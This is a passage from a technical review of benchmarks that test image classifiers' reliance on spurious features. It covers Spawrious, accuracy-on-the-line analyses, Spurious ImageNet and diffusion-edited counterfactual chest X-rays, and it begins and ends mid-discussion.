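| Half as strong | 0.5 | 91.0% | 84.1% |
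| At the threshold | 0.31 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| None | 0 | 67.3% | 84.1% |
| Fully reversed | −1 | 9.0% | 84.1% |

The threshold in this model is always between 0 and 0.5, so the correlation must lose more than half its strength but doesn't have to reverse. If the correlation is removed completely, the classifier scores almost 17 points lower than one that uses the object alone, because it gives most of its weight to a measurement that is now pure noise. The Waterbirds test removes the correlation in this way.

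Trained classifiers show a similar drop. In a simulation with colours and shapes, *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a classifier trained with ERM fell to 14% when a 98% colour correlation reversed, while a predictor that used only shape stayed near 85%.

The change must also be absent from the training data. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) illustrates this with Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour correlates with the label. The usual version has environments with correlations of +90%, +80% and −90%, and classifiers do badly on the −90% environment. Adding an environment at +70% left a large gap between the worst and median environments, but adding one at −80% made the gap much smaller because training could then include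 a reversed correlation.

### Spawrious meets the definition

Both training environments in Spawrious have the correlation in the same direction, and the test reverses it. In O2O-Easy, every desert image in training shows a bulldog. Unless the dog's appearance identifies the breed perfectly, the most accurate rule for the training data is to answer "bulldog" for every desert image, and f_all would do this. If f_core recognises 95% of the dogs, f_all gets about 99.6% of the training images right, because it relies on the dog's appearance only for the 8% with the shared background. On the test, f_all scores 0%, while f_core still scores 95%.

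By the same reasoning, f_all scores 0% on O2O-Hard and on all three M2M splits. It scores at most 25% on O2O-Medium, where the corgis' test background is new. All six splits are therefore well specified, as long as a classifier can recognise more than a quarter of the dogs from their appearance alone.

This applies to ideal predictors. Real classifiers don't follow the background this strictly, and ERM scored far above zero on every split. If the dog's appearance identified every breed perfectly, f_core would be as accurate as f_all in training, and the training data alone would give no reason to prefer the background.

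An experiment by Rammohan and colleagues gives more direct evidence about trained classifiers. They used the small DINOv2 network to classify crops of each image and compared two ways of choosing the crops. One used the network's attention, which it had learned before any training on Spawrious. The other used GradCAM, which highlights the areas that most affect a trained classifier's prediction. On M2M-Hard, the attention crops gave an average accuracy of 82.4% and a worst-group accuracy of 58.1%, compared with 50.7% and 16.4% for the GradCAM crops.

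A score of 16.4% is below the 25% expected from guessing, so those classifiers made systematic errors on at least one group. Rammohan and colleagues attribute such results to overfitting, because a method that learns which image regions to use from data with a spurious correlation may learn to use the spurious feature. The experiment doesn't measure how much of each crop was background, but unrecognisable dogs are a poor explanation for the result, since the same network did much better with other crops of the same images.

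### Accuracy on the line

Researchers often find that models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy. The name for this pattern is accuracy on the line. The formal version first stretches the accuracies with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 98% into about 2. Small differences near 100% then count for more. A set of models f is on the line if, for some slope a and a small tolerance ε,

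$$\left|\Phi^{-1}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\big) - a\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f)\big)\right| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } f$$

In practice, researchers usually report the correlation coefficient R between the stretched accuracies, which also allows a constant gap between the two.

In their audit, Salaudeen and colleagues treat accuracy on the line, the pattern in which models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy, as a warning sign. If a benchmark is well specified, a classifier that relies more on the spurious feature should gain accuracy in distribution and lose it out of distribution, so the pattern should not hold across many models. They derive conditions under which a change of distribution reveals reliance on spurious features, and conclude that the pattern disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading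 datasets they checked still show it. They recommend looking for datasets in which a real-world event, such as a pandemic, changed the spurious correlation.

The argument assumes that models differ mainly in how much they rely on the spurious feature. If they also differ in how well they recognise the object, a benchmark that reverses the correlation can still show accuracy on the line. The table uses the earlier model with v = 2 and a fully reversed test. The weight is how much the classifier counts the background measurement relative to the object measurement.

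| Informativeness of the object, u | Weight on background | In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 96.3% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 98.7% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 99.6% | 81.4% |

The three classifiers with u = 1 show the trade-off that the audit predicts. The three with a weight of 0.5 lie exactly on an upward line (R = 1), even though each would do better on the reversed test if it ignored the background. After the stretching, the penalty is the same size for all three, so it lowers the line without changing its direction.

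Pretrained networks could easily produce "accuracy on the line" on Spawrious, where models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy. A network that has learned more about dogs before training on the benchmark will recognise more of them on any background, even if it relies on the background as much as a weaker network does. Comparing small networks with large ones would mostly measure this difference, so the pattern would depend on the models as well as the benchmark.

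*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) gives experimental evidence that whether the line slopes up or down depends on more than the change in correlation. On Colored MNIST with few wrong training labels, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rose together. With many wrong labels, among models that fitted the training set exactly, out-of-distribution accuracy fell as in-distribution accuracy rose. When training stopped before the models had memorised the noisy labels, the two accuracies again rose together.

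A straight line may also be a poor summary of the relation between the two accuracies. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that, even after the stretching, this relation stays curved on datasets with spurious correlations but becomes straight on datasets without them. R could therefore be positive even if the curve flattens or turns down among the most accurate models.

So accuracy on the line doesn't prove that Spawrious, or any other benchmark with a known reversal, is unfit. It is more worrying for a dataset of field photographs, where nobody knows which correlations changed between training and test. On Spawrious, the designers set the change, and anyone can check the definition from the list of backgrounds.

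The pattern matters for model selection. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found cases in real data where higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower out-of-distribution accuracy. In such cases, selecting models by in-distribution accuracy will miss those with the best out-of-distribution accuracy.

Lynch and colleagues' 2023 selection procedure has this weakness. The in-distribution scores of the methods they compared were also too close together to fit a line, because R would depend on differences of a fraction of a point. A useful test of accuracy on the line with Spawrious would need models with a wider range of in-distribution accuracy. It should also report results separately for each pretrained network, so that differences in how well the networks recognise dogs don't determine the slope.

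### What an average over test images can hide

Even when a whole test set shows accuracy on the line, part of it may show the reverse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find such parts. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test images each model classified correctly. Let s be a list of zeros and ones that marks which of the d test images to keep. The method looks for the S images that make the correlation as negative as possible:

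$$\min_{s\in\{0,1\}^d}\; \text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\, \text{acc}^{\,s}_{\text{OOD}}\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j s_j = S$$

Trying every possible selection would take far too long, so they let each entry of s vary between 0 and 1 and improved s step by step. A search like this could find a negative correlation by chance, so they chose the images using some of the models and calculated the final correlation on others.

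For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset that met the cut-off of R ≤ −0.3. The last column uses ranks instead of accuracies, which reduces the influence of a few unusual models.

| Dataset | R, all test items | Largest reversed subset | R, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 0.98 | 25,000 of 52,823 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
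| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Objects from four photo collections | 0.95 | 800 of 2,656 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 of 129,838 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Objects in four artistic styles | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 | −0.30 | +0.35 |

The chest X-rays and online comments are the most convincing cases because both measures are negative for a large part of the test set. Salaudeen and colleagues report that using ranks leaves their conclusions unchanged, but the sign changes in two rows. For hospital 5 and the artistic styles, a few outliers among the models may account for much of the negative R.

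Randomly chosen subsets generally kept the positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified images usually had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't usually explain the reversal. There were exceptions, such as hospital 5, where the 500 hardest images had an R of −0.51. In general, a reversal needs images that the better models get wrong and the weaker ones get right, as we would expect if the better models had learned a shortcut. The method doesn't identify the shortcut, but one clue is that the selected chest X-rays more often showed a condition of the lining around the lungs (68% compared with 61% overall).

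Spawrious wasn't among these datasets, and this kind of search is less necessary for it. Every image already has a breed and a background label, so researchers can plot a separate line for each group. This would be most useful on O2O-Medium, where the corgis on unfamiliar snow might follow a different pattern from the three breeds on another breed's background.

Models like CLIP, when used without training on a benchmark, should also be plotted separately. In the OODSelect experiments, they showed positive correlations of 0.62 to 1.00 even on the reversed subsets. This isn't evidence that they are robust, because they hadn't explicitly learned from either set of images, so neither set was in-distribution for them.

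### Why benchmarks disagree, and how to check them

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that these benchmarks often rank methods in different orders. This suggests that they don't all measure robustness to spurious correlations. In published results for 22 methods, last-layer retraining was best on Waterbirds and second worst on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in different settings. Scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated. Both benchmarks separated the methods about equally well, so the disagreement wasn't due to one of them having become too easy.

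Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark:

- **ERM Failure.** A classifier trained with ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others.
- **Discriminative Power.** Different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
- **Convergent Validity.** The benchmark should agree with similar benchmarks and disagree with dissimilar ones.

The last requirement needs a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues argue that correlation strength isn't enough, because the effect of a correlation also depends on how easily the network can learn the background and the object. They therefore compare two trained networks. M_ERM uses ordinary training, and M_RW gives each training image a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group. If X and Y are the images and labels of the worst test group, then

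$$K = \log\frac{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

For a single image, if the reweighted network gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 and the ERM network gives it 0.2, K is log 4, or about 1.39. A high K means the spurious correlation accounts for much of the difficulty. On Waterbirds, K rose when the researchers strengthened the correlation and fell when they covered the backgrounds with noise.

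The table gives their results for four image benchmarks. ERM Failure is the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across groups, and Discriminative Power is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods, both in percentage points. Convergent Validity measures how quickly agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in K grows.

| Benchmark | K | ERM Failure | Discriminative Power | Convergent Validity |
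|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour of celebrities | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| MetaShift, cats and dogs | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

ImageNetBG fails all three requirements. It consists of the photographs from nine classes that Xiao and colleagues used, with their original backgrounds. Replacing those backgrounds lowered accuracy in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, so ImageNetBG's K of −0.01 doesn't mean that networks ignore them. The images in this version have no background labels, so the methods used the class labels instead. Reweighting by class can't reduce reliance on the background if the groups don't separate different backgrounds.

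K can also help researchers choose a method for a new dataset. Bell and colleagues chose the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. Compared with choosing a method by its average over many benchmarks, this gave the best worst-group accuracy on five of eight datasets.

### Which requirements Spawrious meets

Bell and colleagues didn't test Spawrious, but its published scores are relevant to the first two requirements. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, ERM's worst-group accuracy on M2M-Hard was 20 points below its average. With eight groups of equal size, that gap implies a standard deviation across groups of at least 7.6 points. The same calculation gives at least 4.1 points for O2O-Easy, the split with the smallest gap. Both are far above the 0.65 for ImageNetBG, so ERM does fail unevenly.

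However, uneven accuracy does not suit Spawrious well as a measure. Bell and colleagues designed it for test sets in which the background is helpful for some groups and misleading for others. In most Spawrious splits, the background is misleading for every test group. A classifier that relied on it completely would score 0% on all of them, so the standard deviation would be zero. Adding test images that pair classes and backgrounds as in training would fix this, because such a classifier would do well on those and badly on the rest.

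The evidence for Discriminative Power is stronger. Across the five methods in the earlier worst-group table, the standard deviation is about 5 points on O2O-Easy and 16 on M2M-Hard, compared with 5.31 for Waterbirds. Spawrious clearly separates the five methods, although they are a small sample and Liu and colleagues developed one of them.

Whether Spawrious has Convergent Validity remains open, and K would be a poor test of it on the M2M splits. The training groups there are equally large, so reweighting has no effect and K would be close to zero however much the network relied on the background. Bell and colleagues also tried GroupDRO in place of reweighting, but that would probably change K little, because GroupDRO and ERM had almost the same worst-group accuracy on M2M-Hard. K would be more informative on the O2O splits, where images with the shared background would get about 11 times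 the weight of the others.

A rougher comparison is possible with three methods that Liu and colleagues tested on both Waterbirds and Spawrious:

| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | GroupDRO | SupER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 95% correlation | 64.9% | 87.2% | 84.4% |
| O2O-Easy | 78.4% | 86.7% | 82.7% |
| Waterbirds, 100% correlation | 46.4% | 56.5% | 79.7% |
| M2M-Hard | 50.7% | 49.9% | 79.9% |

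GroupDRO comes first on the two benchmarks whose training data include some images without the usual background, while SupER is far ahead on the two that have no such exceptions. Convergent Validity requires this kind of agreement between benchmarks. The pattern suggests that the ranking depends more on whether the training data include exceptions than on whether the images are composites or generated. But three methods are too few to establish this, and SupER also beats GroupDRO on O2O-Medium and O2O-Hard, where the training data do include exceptions.

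## Generated tests for ImageNet classifiers: new backgrounds, and context without the object

Spawrious provides both the correlation and the test, because its classifiers train on images whose backgrounds the designers chose. ImageNet classifiers have already learned correlations from photographs, and nobody set how strong those were. Generated images can still test whether a classifier relies on them, either by keeping the object and changing its surroundings or by keeping the surroundings and leaving out the object.

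### The same class on ten backgrounds

Kattakinda, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Invariant Learning via Diffusion Dreamed Distribution Shifts*, kept the object and varied the background. Their dataset, D3S, pairs each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with each of ten backgrounds. To make an image, they pasted an example of the object onto a background picture and gave Stable Diffusion this rough composite and a text prompt.

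With a guide image, the program starts from the composite mixed with some noise, rather than from pure noise, and then removes the noise. With little noise, the result stays close to the composite, including its seams. With more noise, the generator redraws the object and the background together, which can repair the edges and lighting but can also change the object. So the object's pixels don't stay fixed across backgrounds, whereas in a plain composite they can.

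D3S has 120,000 images, an average of 12 for each combination of class and background. People checked the labels of 20,000 images, and 17,866 (89%) passed. Accuracy fell by about 10–15% for standard classifiers, and without the label check, wrong labels alone could have caused much of that drop. CLIP models were the exception. CLIP learned from captioned web images, as Stable Diffusion did, so it may have done better partly because its training data was closer to these images.

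Kattakinda and colleagues also used D3S to separate object features from background features. They trained two sets of features, z_obj and z_bg, to predict the class y and the background b. A penalty discourages each set from carrying information about the other label. In outline, training solves

$$\min\; L(z_{\text{obj}}, y) + L(z_{\text{bg}}, b) + \beta\,\big[I(z_{\text{obj}};\, b) + I(z_{\text{bg}};\, y)\big]$$

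where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, and β is the weight of the penalty. Crossing every class with every background is what makes this reasonable. If most cows stood on grass, any feature that identified cows would also reveal something about the background, and the penalty would discourage it. In D3S the class reveals almost nothing about the background, so a feature can predict one without predicting the other.

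### How much of the drop comes from the background

ImageNet classifiers are trained on photographs, and they do worse on generated images even when no one has deliberately changed the background. For *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) generated images of 100 ImageNet classes from a prompt that named only the class. A ResNet-50 classified 68% of them correctly. Accuracy rose to 74% when they adapted the generator to ImageNet by learning a new "word" for each class from its photographs. The way Stable Diffusion draws a class can therefore lower accuracy by several points on its own, which may explain some of the drop on D3S.

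A fair comparison needs generated images of the object in its usual surroundings. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, 2026) applied a similar control to composites. It pasted each object back onto its own photograph and excluded classifiers whose accuracy changed by more than one point. The remaining 14 classifiers averaged 50.3% accuracy when objects and backgrounds were paired at random, and 43.7% on a pairing that had been hardest for other classifiers. The choice of background therefore still affects ImageNet classifiers' accuracy, even when pasting itself has little net effect on it.

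*CNS-Bench* also replaces the choice between an ordinary and a changed image with a gradual scale. For each class and each kind of change, Dünkel and colleagues trained a small set of extra weights for the generator. If θ stands for the original weights and Δ for the extra ones, the generator uses

$$\theta^{*} = \theta + s\,\Delta$$

and a larger s gives, for example, heavier snow. They left the extra weights switched off for the first denoising steps, which set the layout, so that the object would keep roughly the same shape and position. The smallest s at which a classifier gets an image wrong is its failure point for that image.

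The benchmark covers 14 changes of weather and style at five strengths. The ranking of more than 40 classifiers depended on the kind of change and its strength. A single score for "snow" may therefore reflect how much snow the generator happened to add. The changes also don't test context alone, because heavy snow can cover the object as well as the ground.

The choice of filter also affects how robust a classifier appears. A CLIP-based filter removed 90% of the generated images that no longer showed their class, but it also removed 36% of the good ones. Many of those good images were hard, so a ResNet-50 looked more robust than it was. Dünkel and colleagues combined CLIP with DINOv2 and removed 88% of the bad images but only 12% of the good ones.

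### Spurious ImageNet: a feeder without a hummingbird

The second design began with real photographs. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) looked for harmful spurious features, which can trigger a class by themselves. Its main example is the bird feeder. About 15% of ImageNet's training photographs of hummingbirds show a feeder, and another 15% show part of one. Several classifiers label a feeder with no bird as "hummingbird". ImageNet's test set is unlikely to reveal this error, because feeders in it usually appear with hummingbirds.

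Sometimes two classes share the feature. Water jets appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so classifiers label many fountains as fireboats. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) still uses this example, in a task with fireboats and lifeboats where the water jet is the known shortcut.

To find such features, Neuhaus and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input. They looked at how its internal features vary among the training images of one class, and used principal component analysis to split that variation into separate directions. The network's score for class k is then a sum:

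$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l} \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \text{constant}$$

Each α is the contribution of one direction. For hummingbirds, one direction responds to feeders. The researchers started from a plain grey image and adjusted its pixels to increase one α at a time. If the result showed mainly a feeder and the network confidently classified it as a hummingbird, the feeder was probably a harmful feature.

One researcher inspected ten directions for each of the 1,000 classes, which took about 13 hours, and marked 337 as spurious. A second person checked these and kept 322, in 233 classes. The resulting dataset, Spurious ImageNet, covers 100 of the features with 75 real photographs each. Two people had to agree that each photograph showed the feature but not the object.

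Images were also kept only if at least two of four classifiers predicted the missing object. This selection makes the dataset efficient, but it makes the error rate a poor measure of how often feeders mislead a classifier in general. It also biases results against the four classifiers used to select the images.

The main score is the area under the curve (AUC). For hummingbirds, it is the probability that a real hummingbird photograph gets a higher "hummingbird" score than a photograph with only the feature. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means none. The table gives averages over the 100 classes for networks from 2022 or earlier:

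| Network | Trained on ImageNet only | Pretrained on the version with about 22,000 categories |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.850 | 0.917 |

The larger version of ImageNet has separate categories for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, which probably explains part of the improvement. Training on even larger datasets didn't remove the problem, as a CLIP network fine-tuned on ImageNet scored 0.912.

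A classifier can have a high AUC and still mislabel these photographs. If every hummingbird had a score of 0.99 and every empty feeder 0.90, the AUC would be a perfect 1, but the classifier would still label every empty feeder as a hummingbird.

SpuFix, the method of Neuhaus and colleagues, repairs a network without retraining it by removing the harmful directions' positive contributions to the class score. It raised the AUC of the adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by only 0.6 points. AUC gains for the strongest networks were usually below 0.01.

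### Generating more pictures without the object

Searching for real photographs takes time, and not every picture in Spurious ImageNet misleads every classifier. In *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation*, MaungMaung, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) generated new pictures for six of the dataset's 100 classes. For each class, they chose six photographs that misled all four of their test classifiers and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on them. The classifiers were two versions of ResNet-50, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16.

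Their starting point was DreamBooth, a method that teaches a generator a new subject from a few examples and ties it to a made-up word. They added a similarity loss:

$$L = L_{\text{reference}} + L_{\text{prior}} + \kappa\,\cos\big(\psi_k(x),\, \psi_k(x')\big)$$

The first term is the usual error in predicting noise, measured on the six reference pictures. The second is the same error on ordinary pictures from the original generator, which helps the model retain what it learned before fine-tuning. The third compares a reference picture x with an ordinary generated picture x′, where ψ_k stands for the adversarially trained network's features, weighted by their importance for class k, and κ sets the term's weight. Lowering the loss makes the two pictures less alike, which fits the stated aim of distinguishing spurious pictures from ordinary ones. But the published formula compares two pictures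 that both exist before fine-tuning, so the third term would be constant and could not affect the generator. The actual code presumably compares something that changes during training.

They generated 75 images per class and counted how often each classifier named the missing object. Averaged over the four classifiers, the results were:

| Class (typical feature) | Spurious ImageNet | Generated images |
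|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird (feeder or red flowers) | 56.0% | 87.2% |
| Freight car (graffiti) | 86.0% | 97.7% |
| Fireboat (water jet) | 61.0% | 82.3% |
| Gondola (houses and river) | 68.0% | 100% |
| Flagpole (US flag) | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| Koala (plants) | 46.3% | 63.3% |

The paper reports that the generated images were more misleading in every class except flagpole. For flagpole, the rate rose for three of the four classifiers and fell only for the adversarially trained ResNet-50, from 100% to 98.67%, a difference of one image out of 75. The original flag photographs already misled the classifiers almost every time, so the rate could hardly increase.

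The comparison favours the generated images because their six reference images had already misled all four classifiers, whereas the originals only had to mislead two of a partly different set of four. A generator that copied its references closely would therefore mislead classifiers more often than the average original, even without creating a stronger spurious feature. It would be fairer to compare the generated images with other real photographs that resemble the six references.

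The similarity loss contributed little. Ordinary DreamBooth images misled the classifiers 69.1% of the time, the same as the originals. Training the text encoder as well raised this to 91.2%. Adding the similarity loss gave 83.6%, 88.3% or 93.8%, depending on κ. The results in the table come from the 88.3% setting, which is below the 91.2% reached without the loss.

Image quality is also a concern. When ten people rated a mixture of real and generated images for naturalness, the real ones got the top rating 46% of the time and the generated ones 20%. MaungMaung and colleagues also noticed artefacts in the generated images, but they don't report how many contained the object by mistake, which would make "koala" the right answer. The two-person check behind Spurious ImageNet largely excludes this problem.

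The effect also depended on details of the scene. When the prompt placed the hummingbird's red flower on a beach or in a market, and that setting was clearly visible, the four classifiers no longer all predicted "hummingbird". Changing the flower's colour also changed the prediction. Colour alone wasn't enough, since a backpack in the same style as the flower wasn't classified as "hummingbird".

### Losing an object, or seeing one that isn't there

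The two designs measure different things, and a classifier can pass one and fail the other. Suppose a classifier names a class when the evidence for it exceeds a threshold t. The object adds a, its usual context adds b, and together they exceed t:

| Evidence | Object on a new background | Context without the object |
|---|---|---|
| a > t, b < t | Correct | Correct |
| a < t, b < t | Misses the object | Correct |
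| a > t, b > t | Correct | Names a missing object |
| a < t, b > t | Misses the object | Names a missing object |

A classifier in the second row recognises a hummingbird only when a feeder is present, but never predicts "hummingbird" from the feeder alone. One in the third row recognises hummingbirds anywhere, but also predicts "hummingbird" for feeders with no bird. D3S would reveal only the first problem, and Spurious ImageNet only the second.

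ImageNet classifiers choose among 1,000 classes, which complicates both tests. A new background can add evidence for a different class as well as remove evidence for the right one. A picture without the object may have no correct label. "Bird feeder" isn't one of the classes, so "hummingbird" may be the closest label available. The clearest evidence comes from pictures that contain another ImageNet class. Neuhaus and colleagues show that classifiers label some pictures of bees on a feeder as "hummingbird", although "bee" is also a class.

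A yes-or-no question avoids the forced choice. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, put such questions to models that combine vision and language, using real photographs for the 100 Spurious ImageNet classes. GPT-4 suggested objects that often appear with each class, and an object detector found the photographs with and without them. The table shows how often each model said that the object was present:

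| Model | Object and cue | Object only | Cue only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 98.4% | 91.7% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 97.0% | 83.3% | 18.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2 | 90.6% | 72.9% | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 93.0% | 77.3% | 18.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.7% | 83.8% | 5.2% | 0.2% |

Both effects appear in every model, including Qwen3.5, which came out in 2026, but their sizes are only loosely related across models. Llama-3.2 lost the most accuracy without the cue, yet it reported absent objects less often than three of the other models. Qwen2-VL lost the least accuracy but reported absent objects more often than Llama-3.2 did. These figures describe strong cues rather than typical ones, because Hosseini and colleagues kept the cue with the largest effect for each class and model. They also warn against using the figures to rank models.

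Three of the researchers behind Spurious ImageNet have since found a way to use generated images without testing on them. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, adjust the input C of a diffusion model until a vision-language model says that an object is present and a separate detector finds no sign of it:

$$\min_{C}\; -\log p_{\text{model}}(\text{"Yes"}) \;-\; \log\big(1 - p_{\text{detector}}(\text{object})\big)$$

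The program uses the resulting picture only to search a collection of web pictures for similar real images. It keeps those that mislead the model in the same way, so the final test images don't look generated. This search and a simpler one based on written descriptions together found more than 950,000 images for 380 objects and three models. In a check of ten images per object for one model, PaliGemma, 5.2% did contain the object and another 7.8% were unclear.

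Some of the associations are easy to explain, like water cannons and fireboats, but others would be hard to guess. For example, PaliGemma reported a leopard in pictures of beads, perhaps because some beads have a leopard pattern. Augustin and colleagues also built a smaller benchmark from images that misled two other models, and two people confirmed that the object was absent. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used to select the images, still reported the missing object in 23% of them.

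## Diffusion-edited medical images: reliance as the correlation grows

Spawrious uses correlation strengths of 97% and 87%, but ERM trains on both at once, so the scores can't show how reliance changes as a correlation gets stronger. Researchers in medical imaging have tested this by training classifiers at several correlation strengths and then editing the suspected feature into or out of each test image. Chest X-rays suit this approach because treatment often leaves visible traces, such as the chest drain in patients treated for a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes the drain as a typical shortcut, and *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses it as a test case, with 576 training X-rays that show both a collapsed lung and a drain and 576 that show neither.

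### How the edit works

Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, studied three medical shortcuts: pacemakers for an enlarged heart, chest drains for pneumothorax, and ruler marks for malignant skin lesions. They also tested smiles as a shortcut for age in photographs of faces.

To remove a pacemaker, their method, FastDiME, mixes the real X-ray with noise and then denoises it step by step. A second network, separate from the classifier under test, detects pacemakers and steers each step. This detector needs a clean image, so FastDiME estimates one by solving the noise formula from the first section for x₀:

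$$\bar{x}_t = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\hat{\epsilon}}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

Here ε̂ is the predicted noise. FastDiME then changes the image to lower the detector's confidence that it contains a pacemaker, while a penalty on pixel differences keeps the result close to the original. An older method, DiME, ran a full denoising process at every step to get a clean image. Using the estimate instead cut the time for 1,000 face images from about 12 hours to 46 minutes.

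A mask M_t limits the edit to the area where the estimate clearly differs from the original. Outside that area, the program restores the original image with the right amount of noise for that step:

$$x_t' = M_t\odot x_t^{\text{edited}} + (1-M_t)\odot x_t^{\text{original}}$$

Masking starts halfway through because the early estimates are too blurred. The program creates the mask, so nobody has to outline the pacemaker. The result is a counterfactual image, in which one feature changes and the rest should stay the same. Steering in the other direction adds a pacemaker.

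### Reliance at three correlation strengths

For each shortcut, Weng and colleagues built three training sets, in which 50%, 75% or 100% of the images with a positive label contain the shortcut. The 50% set is balanced, so the shortcut carries no information about the label. They trained a ResNet-18 on each set and tested all three networks on the same balanced images, where half the images with each label contain the shortcut. They then edited every test image, removing the shortcut if it was present and adding it if it was not.

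If f(x) is the classifier's confidence in the positive label for image x, and x′ is the edited version, the main measure is the mean absolute difference over N test images:

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|f(x_i)-f(x_i')\right|$$

It is 0 if the edits change nothing and 1 if every prediction flips with full confidence.

| Shortcut and label | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
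| Chest drain, pneumothorax | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Ruler marks, malignant lesion | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Smile, age | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Reliance rises at every step, but not steadily. For pacemakers, MAD grows by 0.03 between 50% and 75% and by 0.21 between 75% and 100%. If the share of positive images with the shortcut equals the share of negative images without it, the correlation coefficient between shortcut and label is 0, 0.5 and 1 in the three sets, so it increases by the same amount at each step. The rise is closest to steady for chest drains. The first increase for ruler marks, 0.01, may be due to chance, since those networks had only 814 training images and the paper doesn't report how much the results varied between runs.

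The signed averages, which let increases and decreases cancel, help explain why MAD isn't zero at 50%, where the network has no reason to use the shortcut. Removing a pacemaker lowered confidence by 0.40 at 100% and by 0.14 at 75%, but raised it by 0.01 at 50%. Adding one raised confidence by 0.26, 0.03 and 0.02 respectively. Most of the pacemaker MAD of 0.12 at 50% therefore seems to come from small changes in both directions rather than a consistent link between pacemakers and disease. In the smile edits at 50%, confidence fell both when a smile was removed (by 0.09) and when one was added (by 0.04), so the editing itself probably affected the classifier.

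The table can't be used to rank the shortcuts by how much classifiers rely on them, because some edits worked better than others. In a separate test, removing pacemakers changed the pacemaker detector's confidence by an average of 0.76, while removing drains changed the drain detector's confidence by only 0.22. Many drains probably stayed partly visible, so the MAD of 0.13 may understate how much the classifier relied on them.

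### Why an edited pair is more direct than a fall in accuracy

The usual scores also got worse. When the network was trained with a 100% correlation between pacemakers and the class, its AUC, the score used for Spurious ImageNet, fell from 0.98 on images with that correlation to 0.58 on balanced images. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

As with the wildlife cameras, we can't tell from this fall alone what caused it. Weng and colleagues give the example of text markers on X-rays. If most X-rays with pacemakers also had a marker, a network that relied on the marker would show the same fall. Patients with pacemakers may also differ from other patients in age or general health.

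An edited pair avoids this problem, much like swapping the background behind a bird in Waterbirds. If the edit works, the two images differ only in the pacemaker. The test images also don't need diagnoses, because the measure compares two outputs of the same classifier.

### When the edit also changes the disease

A diffusion model can learn the same spurious correlation as the classifier. If most pacemakers in its training data appear next to enlarged hearts, removing the pacemaker may also make the heart look smaller. For small edits, the change in confidence is roughly

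$$f(x)-f(x') \approx a\,\Delta s + b\,\Delta d$$

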